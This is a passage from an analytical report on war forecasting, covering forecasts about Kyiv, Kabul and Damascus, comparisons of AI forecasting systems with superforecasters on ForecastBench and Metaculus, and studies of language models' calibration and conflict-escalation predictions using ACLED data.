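The six-city forecast stayed at about 70% until mid-March. This was partly excusable, because Russia took Kherson in the first days of March and was besieging Mariupol, so it would need only one more city if Mariupol fell. The blogger's review treats the question as mainly a bet on Kharkiv, which is close to the Russian border and easier to supply than the outskirts of Kyiv. But the crowd still expected a lot of Russia. If Kyiv had at most a 39% chance of falling by June, at least 31 of the 70 points must have come from cases in which Kyiv held and Russia took three other cities. So even if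 Kyiv held, the crowd gave Russia at least an even chance of taking Kharkiv, Odesa or Lviv.

The forecasters knew that Russia was failing at Kyiv, but they were slow to conclude that its army was weaker than they had assumed. Then the forecast dropped from 53% on March 21 to 7% within about a week. Here the crowd seems to have been following the news, since by that time Russia was claiming that it had attacked Kyiv only to tie down Ukrainian troops. By mid-April the forecast was 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Russia ended up with two of the six cities, Kherson and Mariupol.

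Some forecasts about the war can't be scored. On March 21, Metaculus gave a 92% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv, while Insight Prediction gave 52% on an almost identical question. Russian units had fought at the edges of the city, so the answer depended on where Kyiv began and which reports counted. Metaculus eventually resolved its question, *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, as "ambiguous."

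### Eleven days in Syria

Syria's civil war had been almost frozen since a ceasefire in March 2020. President Bashar al-Assad held most of the country with the help of Russian aircraft and of fighters backed by Iran. Other governments behaved as if he would stay in power. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, and in July 2024 Italy announced it would send an ambassador back to Damascus.

On November 27, 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that was formerly al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, attacked government positions near Aleppo, the country's second-largest city. Two days later, the Kremlin's spokesman called on Syria's authorities to restore order in the area as soon as possible, which suggests that Moscow may not have expected Assad to fall. The rebels held most of Aleppo by November 30. They took Hama on December 5 and then moved on Homs, the last large city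 on the road to Damascus. American officials told CNN only then that Assad could lose power within days. Rebels entered Damascus on December 8, and Assad fled to Russia.

The officials who spoke to CNN were right, but by then the rebels had already taken two of Syria's largest cities. A useful forecast would have had to come in late November, when a limited rebel advance must have seemed much more likely than the end of the Assad family's 54-year rule. Base rates supported that view, since Assad had survived 13 years of war, including several years in which he controlled much less of the country.

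### Did forecasters neglect the will to fight?

In Kabul and Damascus, people expected the government to last longer than it did, and in Kyiv they expected it to fall much sooner, so a general bias toward predicting either collapse or stability cannot explain both errors. In each war, though, the side with more soldiers or aircraft did worse than forecasters expected. The Afghan army outnumbered the Taliban about four to one in Biden's figures, Assad had an air force, unlike the rebels, and Russia had roughly four times as many active troops as Ukraine. This suggests that forecasters counted troops and equipment but neglected whether soldiers would fight. Berrier told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

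It is easy to explain an army's collapse or survival afterward by its will to fight, but forecasters can use that explanation only if they can see some sign of it beforehand. Hanania proposed one in an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He had expected Ukraine to go the way of Kabul, and wrote that he should have noticed that the Afghan government was losing territory even with American support, while Ukraine had been defending itself adequately in the Donbas since 2014. A forecaster could ask whether an army has recently held its ground without foreign forces fighting beside it. The same test would have suggested that Assad's army was vulnerable in 2024, when Russia was busy in Ukraine and a war with Israel had weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him.

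But fitting three wars after the event is weak evidence for the rule, and an older Afghan war counts against it. In 1988, American intelligence agencies judged that the communist government in Kabul would not last long without the Soviet troops supporting it. The troops left in February 1989, and the government lasted until April 1992. It was still receiving Soviet money and weapons, so perhaps the rule should cover supplies as well as troops, but with enough such amendments it would fit any war.

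An army's will to fight is hard to forecast partly because it depends on what its soldiers expect of one another. Soldiers have a reason to stay if they think their comrades will hold the line, and a reason to leave first if they think the others are about to go. In Afghanistan, the Taliban negotiated surrenders with local commanders, and each surrender made the next one easier to get. A few early events might determine whether an army holds for years or dissolves in a week, and good information about its morale may not show which will happen. Ghani left Kabul, while Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, stayed in Kyiv. On Polymarket, the probability that Zelensky would still be president on April 22 fell to 12% early in the invasion and was back up to 80% by March 14.

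Forecasters may also have relied too much on the most recent war they remembered. *The Economist* compared Kyiv with Baghdad, and Hanania compared it with Kabul. In Fox News' *Russian airstrikes kill 21 people in Northeast Ukraine*, Rebekah Koffler, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, said that the withdrawal from Afghanistan had influenced the officials who expected Kyiv to fall. Milley had been surprised to see Kabul collapse in 11 days, and six months later he warned that Kyiv could fall in three days. That would fit Betts's argument that correcting one kind of intelligence error tends to produce another.

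Extreme forecasts that followed the prevailing view scored badly in all three wars. Someone who held that view might have given Kabul a 10% chance of falling within a month on August 1, 2021, Kyiv a 90% chance on February 24, 2022, and Damascus a 10% chance on November 27, 2024. Each forecast would have had a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. These wars are famous because they surprised people, though, and a forecaster who always said 50% would do badly on the many offensives that go more or less as expected.

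Cohen and O'Brien want outsiders to record what analysts predict and confront them with their errors. The aim is to make analysts think about the causes, not to banish them. Cohen and O'Brien note that few people have a professional incentive to do this checking. AI forecasters have had such records since 2024, because researchers enter them in tournaments and score every answer.

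## AI forecasters against top human forecasters, 2024–2026

When *ForecastBench* began testing language models in 2024, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best of them. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters scored about as well as superforecasters on that benchmark and professional forecasters in live Metaculus contests. Only a small share of the questions in these tests were about wars.

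### How an AI forecaster works

A single run of a language model may miss an important report or start from the wrong base rate. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that deals with this in four steps:

1. Several copies of a model research the question separately. Each copy chooses its own searches of a news database and uses what it finds to choose the next search.
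2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A further model, the supervisor, looks for points on which the copies disagree and runs new searches to settle them, for example by looking up a base rate. It then gives one probability.
4. A formula fitted to past errors adjusts that probability.

In the third step, a simple average of the copies' forecasts was hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all the forecasts, judge their merits and produce a final number, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when they asked it only to find disagreements among the forecasts and check the facts behind them.

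The formula in the last step, called Platt scaling, works on log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

If b is zero, this is the extremizing formula that the Good Judgment Project used on its volunteers' forecasts. A nonzero b shifts all forecasts toward yes or toward no.

Cassi AI, a company whose system led ForecastBench in July 2026, uses a similar design. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent articles, and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then forecast, and another model analyzes their reasoning to produce the final probability. If the question is whether a government will fall by June, the sub-questions might include whether any army units have changed sides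 and how often governments in similar trouble have survived.

On past ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, it did slightly worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price did better than the price alone. Its forecasts therefore contained some information that traders had missed or underweighted.

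### The parity result

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" by filling templates with figures from databases of stock prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia entries and armed conflict. "Market questions" come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill, because many concern one-off events, while models have a natural advantage at looking up data and working out base rates.

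AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on dataset and market questions combined, and that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, up from just one shortly before.

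The institute tested whether each system differed from the superforecasters by more than chance would explain. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these shows a difference, but a test on few questions would often miss one. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August, and *Foresight Arena*'s simulations suggest that it takes thousands of forecasts to tell two good forecasters apart. The institute notes that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

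The two sides also answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering new questions ever since. To compare them, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. The comparison is fair only if market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026.

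Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The article calls the human baseline a frozen snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. It also argues that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. These are good reasons to think superforecasters could do better than their ForecastBench score. But the benchmark's human entry is the median of 39 people's forecasts, so it already has some of the benefit of pooling.

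Superforecasters had expected the gap to close later. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters said an early AI win would mean little, because the benchmark has many data-heavy questions and tests new AI systems every two weeks, so one would eventually pass the human score by luck. Cassi's score on market questions passed the superforecasters' on June 29, 2026.

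The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint about the old baseline, but it does not appear to have published results by early December. Alexander (2026), of the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 19) that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and still cited the July announcement as evidence.

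### Copying the market price

Each market question in ForecastBench includes the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a model can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that in an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated what such a copier would score. The benchmark uses a "Brier Index," which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty. Higher is better. The table converts the index back into Brier scores.

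| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price in the question | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

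The plain models did barely better than someone who always said 50% when they weren't shown the market price. They did far better when they were shown it, but would have done even better if they had just repeated it.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After correction for multiple testing, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The test is somewhat harsh because it uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the question, so a forecaster could improve on the older price and still lose to the newer one. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than copying the older price.

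Before the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly beat the due-date price. Dominus argues that these two results should not be corrected, because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it had topped the same leaderboard.

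A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it, because a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written explanations refer to them. Good Judgment cites a more direct test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did as well as the market, and in explaining its forecast for one meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Superforecasters beat the market. But the comparison covers little more than a dozen decisions, because the Federal Reserve sets rates only eight times a year, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts.

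Copying crowd forecasts matters most when the crowd is wrong. In the first days of the war in Ukraine, an AI forecaster that copied Metaculus would have wrongly predicted that Kyiv would probably fall, and officials who consulted it would have learned only what they could have read on the site.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten of its professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as the AI "bots." The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),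 where each probability is the one that team gave to the actual outcome, so a tie scores zero.

The scores below are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows what each score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for professionals | Bots' probability if professionals gave 70% |
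|---|---|---|---|
| July–Sept. 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| Oct.–Dec. 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| Jan.–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 70% |

The bots showed no progress over the first four seasons, then nearly caught up with the professionals within a year. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence of which team is better. The improvement from spring to summer is also too small to distinguish from luck. When Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin," the newest published results were from 2025.

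The near tie applies to a team of the best bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots that entered in the summer, the score was −12.08. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the spring analysis, breaks the result down by question type. The bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on questions that asked for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Whether a government will fall is a yes-or-no question. The samples are small, however. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of all the spring questions, but the overall score was close because the bots' wins tended to be larger.

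AI systems have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points to the leading human's 621, and that AI held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time.

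De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches, and one win over a single season is weak evidence that AI is better. The spring cup had only about fifty questions. The top human forecasters also have help from AI, which they already use to find information. Still, de Neufville has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

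### Too sure or too cautious?

Tests of the models' calibration seem to conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. Five leading models saw only each question and its rules, with no news. All were overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude beat the base rate, by about 6%. Alur and colleagues found that the models in their system instead hedge toward 50%, perhaps because of training on human feedback. These models may give 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%.

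Part of the contradiction seems to come from how KalshiBench asked for probabilities. Models had to answer yes or no and then state their confidence that the answer was "yes," but some apparently stated their confidence in whichever answer they had given. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% on only one of 300 questions. About 40% of the events happened, so if it had expected nearly all of them to happen, it would have been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must have answered "no" to many questions while giving a high number. The published calibration error treats a confident "no" as a confident "yes."

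A safer measure compares each model's average confidence, in whichever direction, with how often its answer was right.

| Model | Average confidence | Right | Gap in points | Published calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 28.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 39.5 |
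| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 29.7 |

The models are still overconfident on this measure, but much less so. Most are about as overconfident as Tetlock's experts, whose gap was 12 points, and Claude is closer to the Good Judgment volunteers, whose gap was about 2. This also weakens Nel's conclusion, based mainly on GPT-5.2's score, that longer reasoning harms calibration. Wilson compared two versions of each of eight models in the spring contest on Metaculus, and the version set to reason for longer scored better every time.

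The rest of the difference probably comes from the information the models had. A model that gives 80% without access to news is more confident than its information justifies. A model given dozens of recent articles may have good grounds for 85% and still give 60%. Averaging several runs also pulls forecasts toward the middle. The same correction can therefore help one system and hurt another. The extremizing formula with a = 2 would move a cautious forecaster's 60% to 69%. If those events happen 85% of the time, the expected Brier score would improve from 0.19 to 0.15. The formula would move an overconfident forecaster's 80% to 94%. If those events happen 65% of the time, the expected score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.31.

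Models still showed little skill without search in a newer and larger test. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and no other information. On questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for always giving the base rate. That is 11% to 15% better, but some of the advantage may be leakage, because three of the four models have listed training cutoffs after that date. Newer and more expensive versions were no more accurate. The Claude models also tended to give similar, hedged forecasts and make similar errors, so pooling them would help less than pooling forecasters who make different mistakes.

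### How much of this concerns war?

According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench's results, some of the benchmark's dataset questions draw on ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a database of political violence around the world. But the July announcement gives one ranking for all dataset questions, so a system could rank above the superforecasters by forecasting stock prices and temperatures well, even if it forecast conflicts badly. The ranking on market questions also mixes subjects, and half of those questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which implies that their outcomes are nearly certain.

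The separate scores for geopolitics come from tiny samples. KalshiBench has a "World" category with six questions, of which Claude Opus 4.5 got three right, with a Brier score of 0.262. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, at most 34 of each model's roughly 1,500 later questions were about geopolitics:

| Model | Geopolitics | All topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.102 | 0.183 |
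| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (28 questions) | 0.138 | 0.189 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.143 | 0.210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.149 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.229 | 0.192 |

The older of two Claude Opus versions had the best score on geopolitics and the newer had the worst. Even Qwen 7B, a small model that did worse than the base rate overall, easily beat the newer version. This looks like chance, because five questions on which the older version was nearly certain and right while the newer was nearly certain and wrong would account for the whole difference between them. Even the best score may not be impressive, since always forecasting the base rate would score 0.104 if only four of the 34 events happened.

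Forecasters disagree about whether the models' skill on other subjects will carry over to wars. In the February survey, many respondents expected AI to struggle with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse and context matters. De Neufville used to put more weight on human judgment about context. He now thinks that people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and in a war it could read local reports of desertions or surrenders that few foreign analysts see. De Neufville also values AI for grounding its forecasts in historical base rates, but in November 2024 those rates favored Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell the next month.

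Officials deciding whether to start a war also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a government is to fall if its capital is attacked. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that experts he spoke to thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

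Testing AI properly on war would take far more than 34 questions. Researchers can write that many using ACLED's records of violence, which let them ask about fighting in many countries at once and check the answers within weeks.

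## Escalation forecasts for 22 conflict zones

A language model may forecast a war badly because it relies on a fixed assumption about the country, regardless of recent events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two models for such assumptions by giving them only a country's name and a time period and asking whether armed conflict there would escalate. The 22 countries included Myanmar, Sudan, Israel and Iran, with Belarus and Poland as peaceful comparisons.

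Nemkova scored the answers against ACLED's records. A case counted as an escalation if deaths over a 30-day period exceeded 130% of a rolling two-week baseline. The data ran from January 2020 to February 2026. Nemkova fitted a simple statistical model to the earliest 60% of each country's months and kept the last 30 months, 660 cases in all, for the test. Deaths escalated in 132 of them, or 20%.

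Nemkova also measured how unevenly the media cover wars by dividing the number of English-language news articles about a country by the number of events ACLED recorded there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but only 4.2 per event because it also had the most events. Models learn largely from English text on the web, so they may know much less about Myanmar's war than about Israel's.

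### The same answer every month

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation for all 210 cases in the seven least-covered wars, although only 53 escalated. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted no escalation for all 120 cases in the four most-covered countries (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland), so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023.

Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of escalations that the forecaster caught:

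F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the least-covered wars, Llama's precision was 53/210, or 0.252, and its recall was 1. Its F1 was therefore 0.403, the same score a forecaster would get by always answering yes.

The statistical model was a logistic regression on eleven numbers describing the latest 30 days of violence, such as total deaths, the death toll of the deadliest event, and whether the last two weeks were worse than the two before. None of the numbers identified the country. The counts in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall, so a few may be slightly off.

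| Forecaster | "Yes" answers | Correct "yes" answers | F1 | Wrong answers out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 660 | 132 (20%) | 0.333 | 80% |
| Always no | 0 | – | 0 | 20% |
| Regression without country names | 256 | 78 (30%) | 0.402 | 35% |
| Llama, country and dates only | 456 | 110 (24%) | 0.374 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 273 | 68 (25%) | 0.333 | 41% |
| Llama with event counts | 201 | 42 (21%) | 0.252 | 38% |
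| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 | 24 (16%) | 0.168 | 36% |

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and the results for individual countries support this. GPT-4o answered yes for all 30 months in Sudan, Haiti, Mali, Myanmar and Burkina Faso, and no for all 30 in Ethiopia, where deaths escalated in 11 of those months.

It is less clear that media coverage explains the categories. Llama also answered yes to every case in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, and Israel has the most coverage per event. Llama seems to have answered yes for any country it associated with war. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't show what caused the pattern, since neither company has disclosed what its model was trained on.

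### What F1 rewards

Escalations happened less than half the time in every country, so a forecaster who knew nothing else would be right most often by always saying no. That strategy gets an F1 score of zero, and the same forecaster would get the best F1 by always saying yes. The two models' failures therefore partly reflect opposite answers to whether a missed escalation or a false alarm is worse, a question that was not part of Nemkova's test.

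In the most-covered countries, GPT-4o forecast no escalation all 120 times and was right 96% of the time. The regression predicted all five escalations but raised 17 false alarms, so it was right 86% of the time. Its F1 was 0.370, and GPT-4o's was zero. An aid agency deciding where to store food might well prefer the regression if it considers missed escalations worse than false alarms, but that preference is little evidence of which model better captured the course of the wars.

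F1 also ignores probabilities, so it cannot measure calibration. One rough way to estimate probabilities is to replace each forecaster's yes and no answers with how often deaths escalated after each. For the regression, that was 30% after a yes and 13% after a no. Using those rates as forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.153. The same calculation gives 0.156 for Llama and 0.158 for GPT-4o, while always forecasting the 20% base rate gives 0.160. Even with rates taken from the outcomes being forecast, the best of the three was only 4% better than the base rate.

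The test was also nearly impossible for the models because Nemkova asked whether the next month would be 30% deadlier than a baseline without giving them the baseline. Both models came out in 2024, and the test months run from about September 2023 to February 2026, so their training data could not have included the recent death toll for most of those months. A human expert given only the word "Ethiopia" and a date in 2025 would probably also give the same answer every month. The study is good evidence that the models have fixed priors about countries, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast if given current news.

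### Adding event counts

Nemkova then added the number of violent events in each of three recent months to the prompt. F1 fell for both models in countries with little or moderate coverage. It rose only in the most-covered group, where GPT-4o now predicted three of the five escalations. Overall, GPT-4o's yes answers were right 16% of the time, worse than picking cases at random.

The regression did more than twice as well as the models, but it used deaths as well as events, and its data included the latest 30 days, which the models' counts left out. Nemkova treats these as the same kind of data and concludes that the problem must be how the models interpret numbers, but the comparison is not quite fair. The counts also helped in some places. In Myanmar, they cut GPT-4o's yes answers from 30 to about five, and it still caught all three escalations.

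The models may have done poorly elsewhere because they treated a rising count as a sign of further escalation. After a surge the baseline is already high, so another 30% increase may be less likely than it looks.

### Asking the model to think again

Many developers ask a model to review its own reasoning before answering. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested whether this helps, using 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The models received 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators, and the forecasts of two statistical models. They had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the two-week baseline, which happened in 65 cases (21%).

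The six versions of the procedure differed by one step at a time. The results are for Llama and use the majority answer from three runs.

| Procedure | F1 | Escalations caught, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no review | 0.278 | 25 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 | 33 |
| Reflection guided by five questions about the evidence | 0.296 | 33 |
| The same, plus a list of seven kinds of uncertainty | 0.304 | 33 |
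| The same, with a corrective step chosen at random | 0.338 | 38 |
| The same, with a corrective step matched to the uncertainty | 0.379 | 44 |

In the last version, a model that found conflicting sources had to compare them one by one, and a model that found the evidence inconsistent over time had to give more weight to the most recent reports. The guiding questions added nothing to free reflection, and naming the kind of uncertainty added almost nothing. F1 improved when the model's next step depended on the kind of uncertainty it had named.

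The last version scored 0.101 higher than the first (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.185). It is doubtful that matching the step to the problem mattered, because the difference between the last two versions could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, random steps scored slightly higher than matched ones (0.345 against 0.328). On 300 cases from 12 other countries, the matched version scored 0.280, ordinary guided reflection 0.290, and a single answer 0.260.

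Answering yes to every question would have scored 0.347 on the main 310 cases. Only one of Llama's six versions beat that score, and none of GPT-4o's did. That Llama version answered yes in more than half the cases, and about 26% of those answers were right.

Nemkova and Indukuri also recalibrated the models' stated confidence with Platt scaling and calculated Brier scores. All six versions scored 0.165 or 0.166. Forecasting the 21% base rate for every case would score 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.166, so the models' recalibrated confidence was no more useful than the base rate. Reflection changed which cases the models answered yes to, but it did not improve their recalibrated probabilities.

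The calculation might be too harsh if the models stated their confidence in whichever answer they gave, as some apparently did in KalshiBench, because the recalibration would then not distinguish yes answers from no answers. But the answers themselves added little information. Deaths escalated in 26% of the cases where the best version answered yes and 15% of those where it answered no. Using those rates as forecasts would score 0.162, only 2% better than the base rate.

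### Newer models on the same records

Newer models have answered ForecastBench's questions about ACLED data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that searches the web and, after each search, updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence. The forecaster beat several leading systems on 400 ForecastBench questions, 40 of which were about conflict.

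Those 40 questions were easy. Half asked whether a type of event, such as protests in Sri Lanka, would be more frequent over 30 days than its average for the past year, and five of the 20 resolved yes. The other half asked whether a count would exceed ten times its usual level, and none did. One of these would have resolved yes only if more than ten people had died in political violence in Finland within 30 days. Someone who gave 25% to every question of the first kind and 0% to every question of the second would score 0.094 without reading any news. Murphy notes that every system did well on these questions because the base rates were so extreme. The AI systems' good record on ForecastBench therefore comes partly from conflict questions that require little knowledge of conflict.

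A statistical forecast is a harder standard, and *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) used one on 72 ACLED questions. The recalibrated average of several time-series methods scored 0.155. Mixing in forecasts from four open-weight models, which saw only the question, its rules and the date, improved the score to 0.149. The sample is too small to rule out luck, but adding the models also helped across all 4,974 questions in the study. It improved the Brier score of the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical method, by about 3%, even though the best model alone scored 25% worse than that forecast.

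Adding a weak forecaster's predictions to a strong one's can help if the weak forecaster tends to predict lower when the strong one is too high, and higher when it is too low. The models' fixed beliefs about which countries are prone to war could help in this way, since a short run of event counts lacks that information. Nemkova did not test whether adding the models' answers to the regression would have improved it.

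### Systems built for the job

Researchers forecast political violence with statistics well before they tried language models. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, its Conflict Alert System (CAST) predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province for each of the next six four-week periods, with new forecasts published every week. For May 2025, ACLED (2025) forecast 14,583 events worldwide. The method combines many decision trees, each of which sorts places by their characteristics. Most of the inputs describe recent violence, including in neighboring provinces, and the rest cover factors such as peace agreements, population and political institutions. CAST also gives a high and a low figure based on its past errors in each place.

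CAST's accuracy is hard for outsiders to judge. ACLED says it publishes accuracy figures alongside the forecasts, but the methodology contains none. ACLED's *CAST monthly results* file, which lists forecasts next to observed counts, is on a restricted page.

VIEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths instead of events. It makes monthly forecasts for every country, and for squares about 55 kilometers wide in Africa and the Middle East. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. In an earlier VIEWS contest, on changes in the number of deaths, most of the entries did worse than a forecast of no change, including some sophisticated machine-learning models with far more data than Nemkova's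 regression.

The new contest asked for probabilities across the full range of possible outcomes, because an average doesn't distinguish a small risk of war from steady low-level violence. A country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month, and otherwise none, has an expected toll of 1.2. A country where one or two people die every month can have the same expected toll, but only the first country needs a warning about a possible war.

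### Why past violence predicts so well

Both war and peace tend to persist. Hegre and colleagues found no deaths from this kind of conflict in 87% of country-months, and in 99% of months for individual map squares. A forecaster who copies last month's figure will therefore be exactly right most of the time. Countries at war usually remain at war, partly because fighting leaves behind armed groups, grievances and a damaged economy. Researchers call this pattern the conflict trap.

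Recent violence is a good predictor of how violent a place will be but a poor predictor of sudden change. Hegre and colleagues note that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. In Syria, where the war had been almost frozen before November 2024, a forecast based on recent violence would have given little sign that Assad was about to fall. Nemkova's question is about change from the baseline, so past violence loses much of its advantage as a predictor, which helps explain why the regression was only slightly better than the base rate.

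Recent violence is also harder to measure during a war than afterward. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) shows that ACLED's latest counts are incomplete and grow as reports come in, so forecasts that treat them as final are likely to be biased and too certain. Suppose 100 people died in the past two weeks but the database has recorded only 80 deaths. A forecaster using that count would set the threshold for a 30% escalation at 104 deaths instead of 130 and overestimate the chance of crossing it. Researchers who test forecasts on old data usually have the completed counts, so regressions like Nemkova's would probably do somewhat worse in a live war.

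## Ukrainian territory and the slant of English-language news

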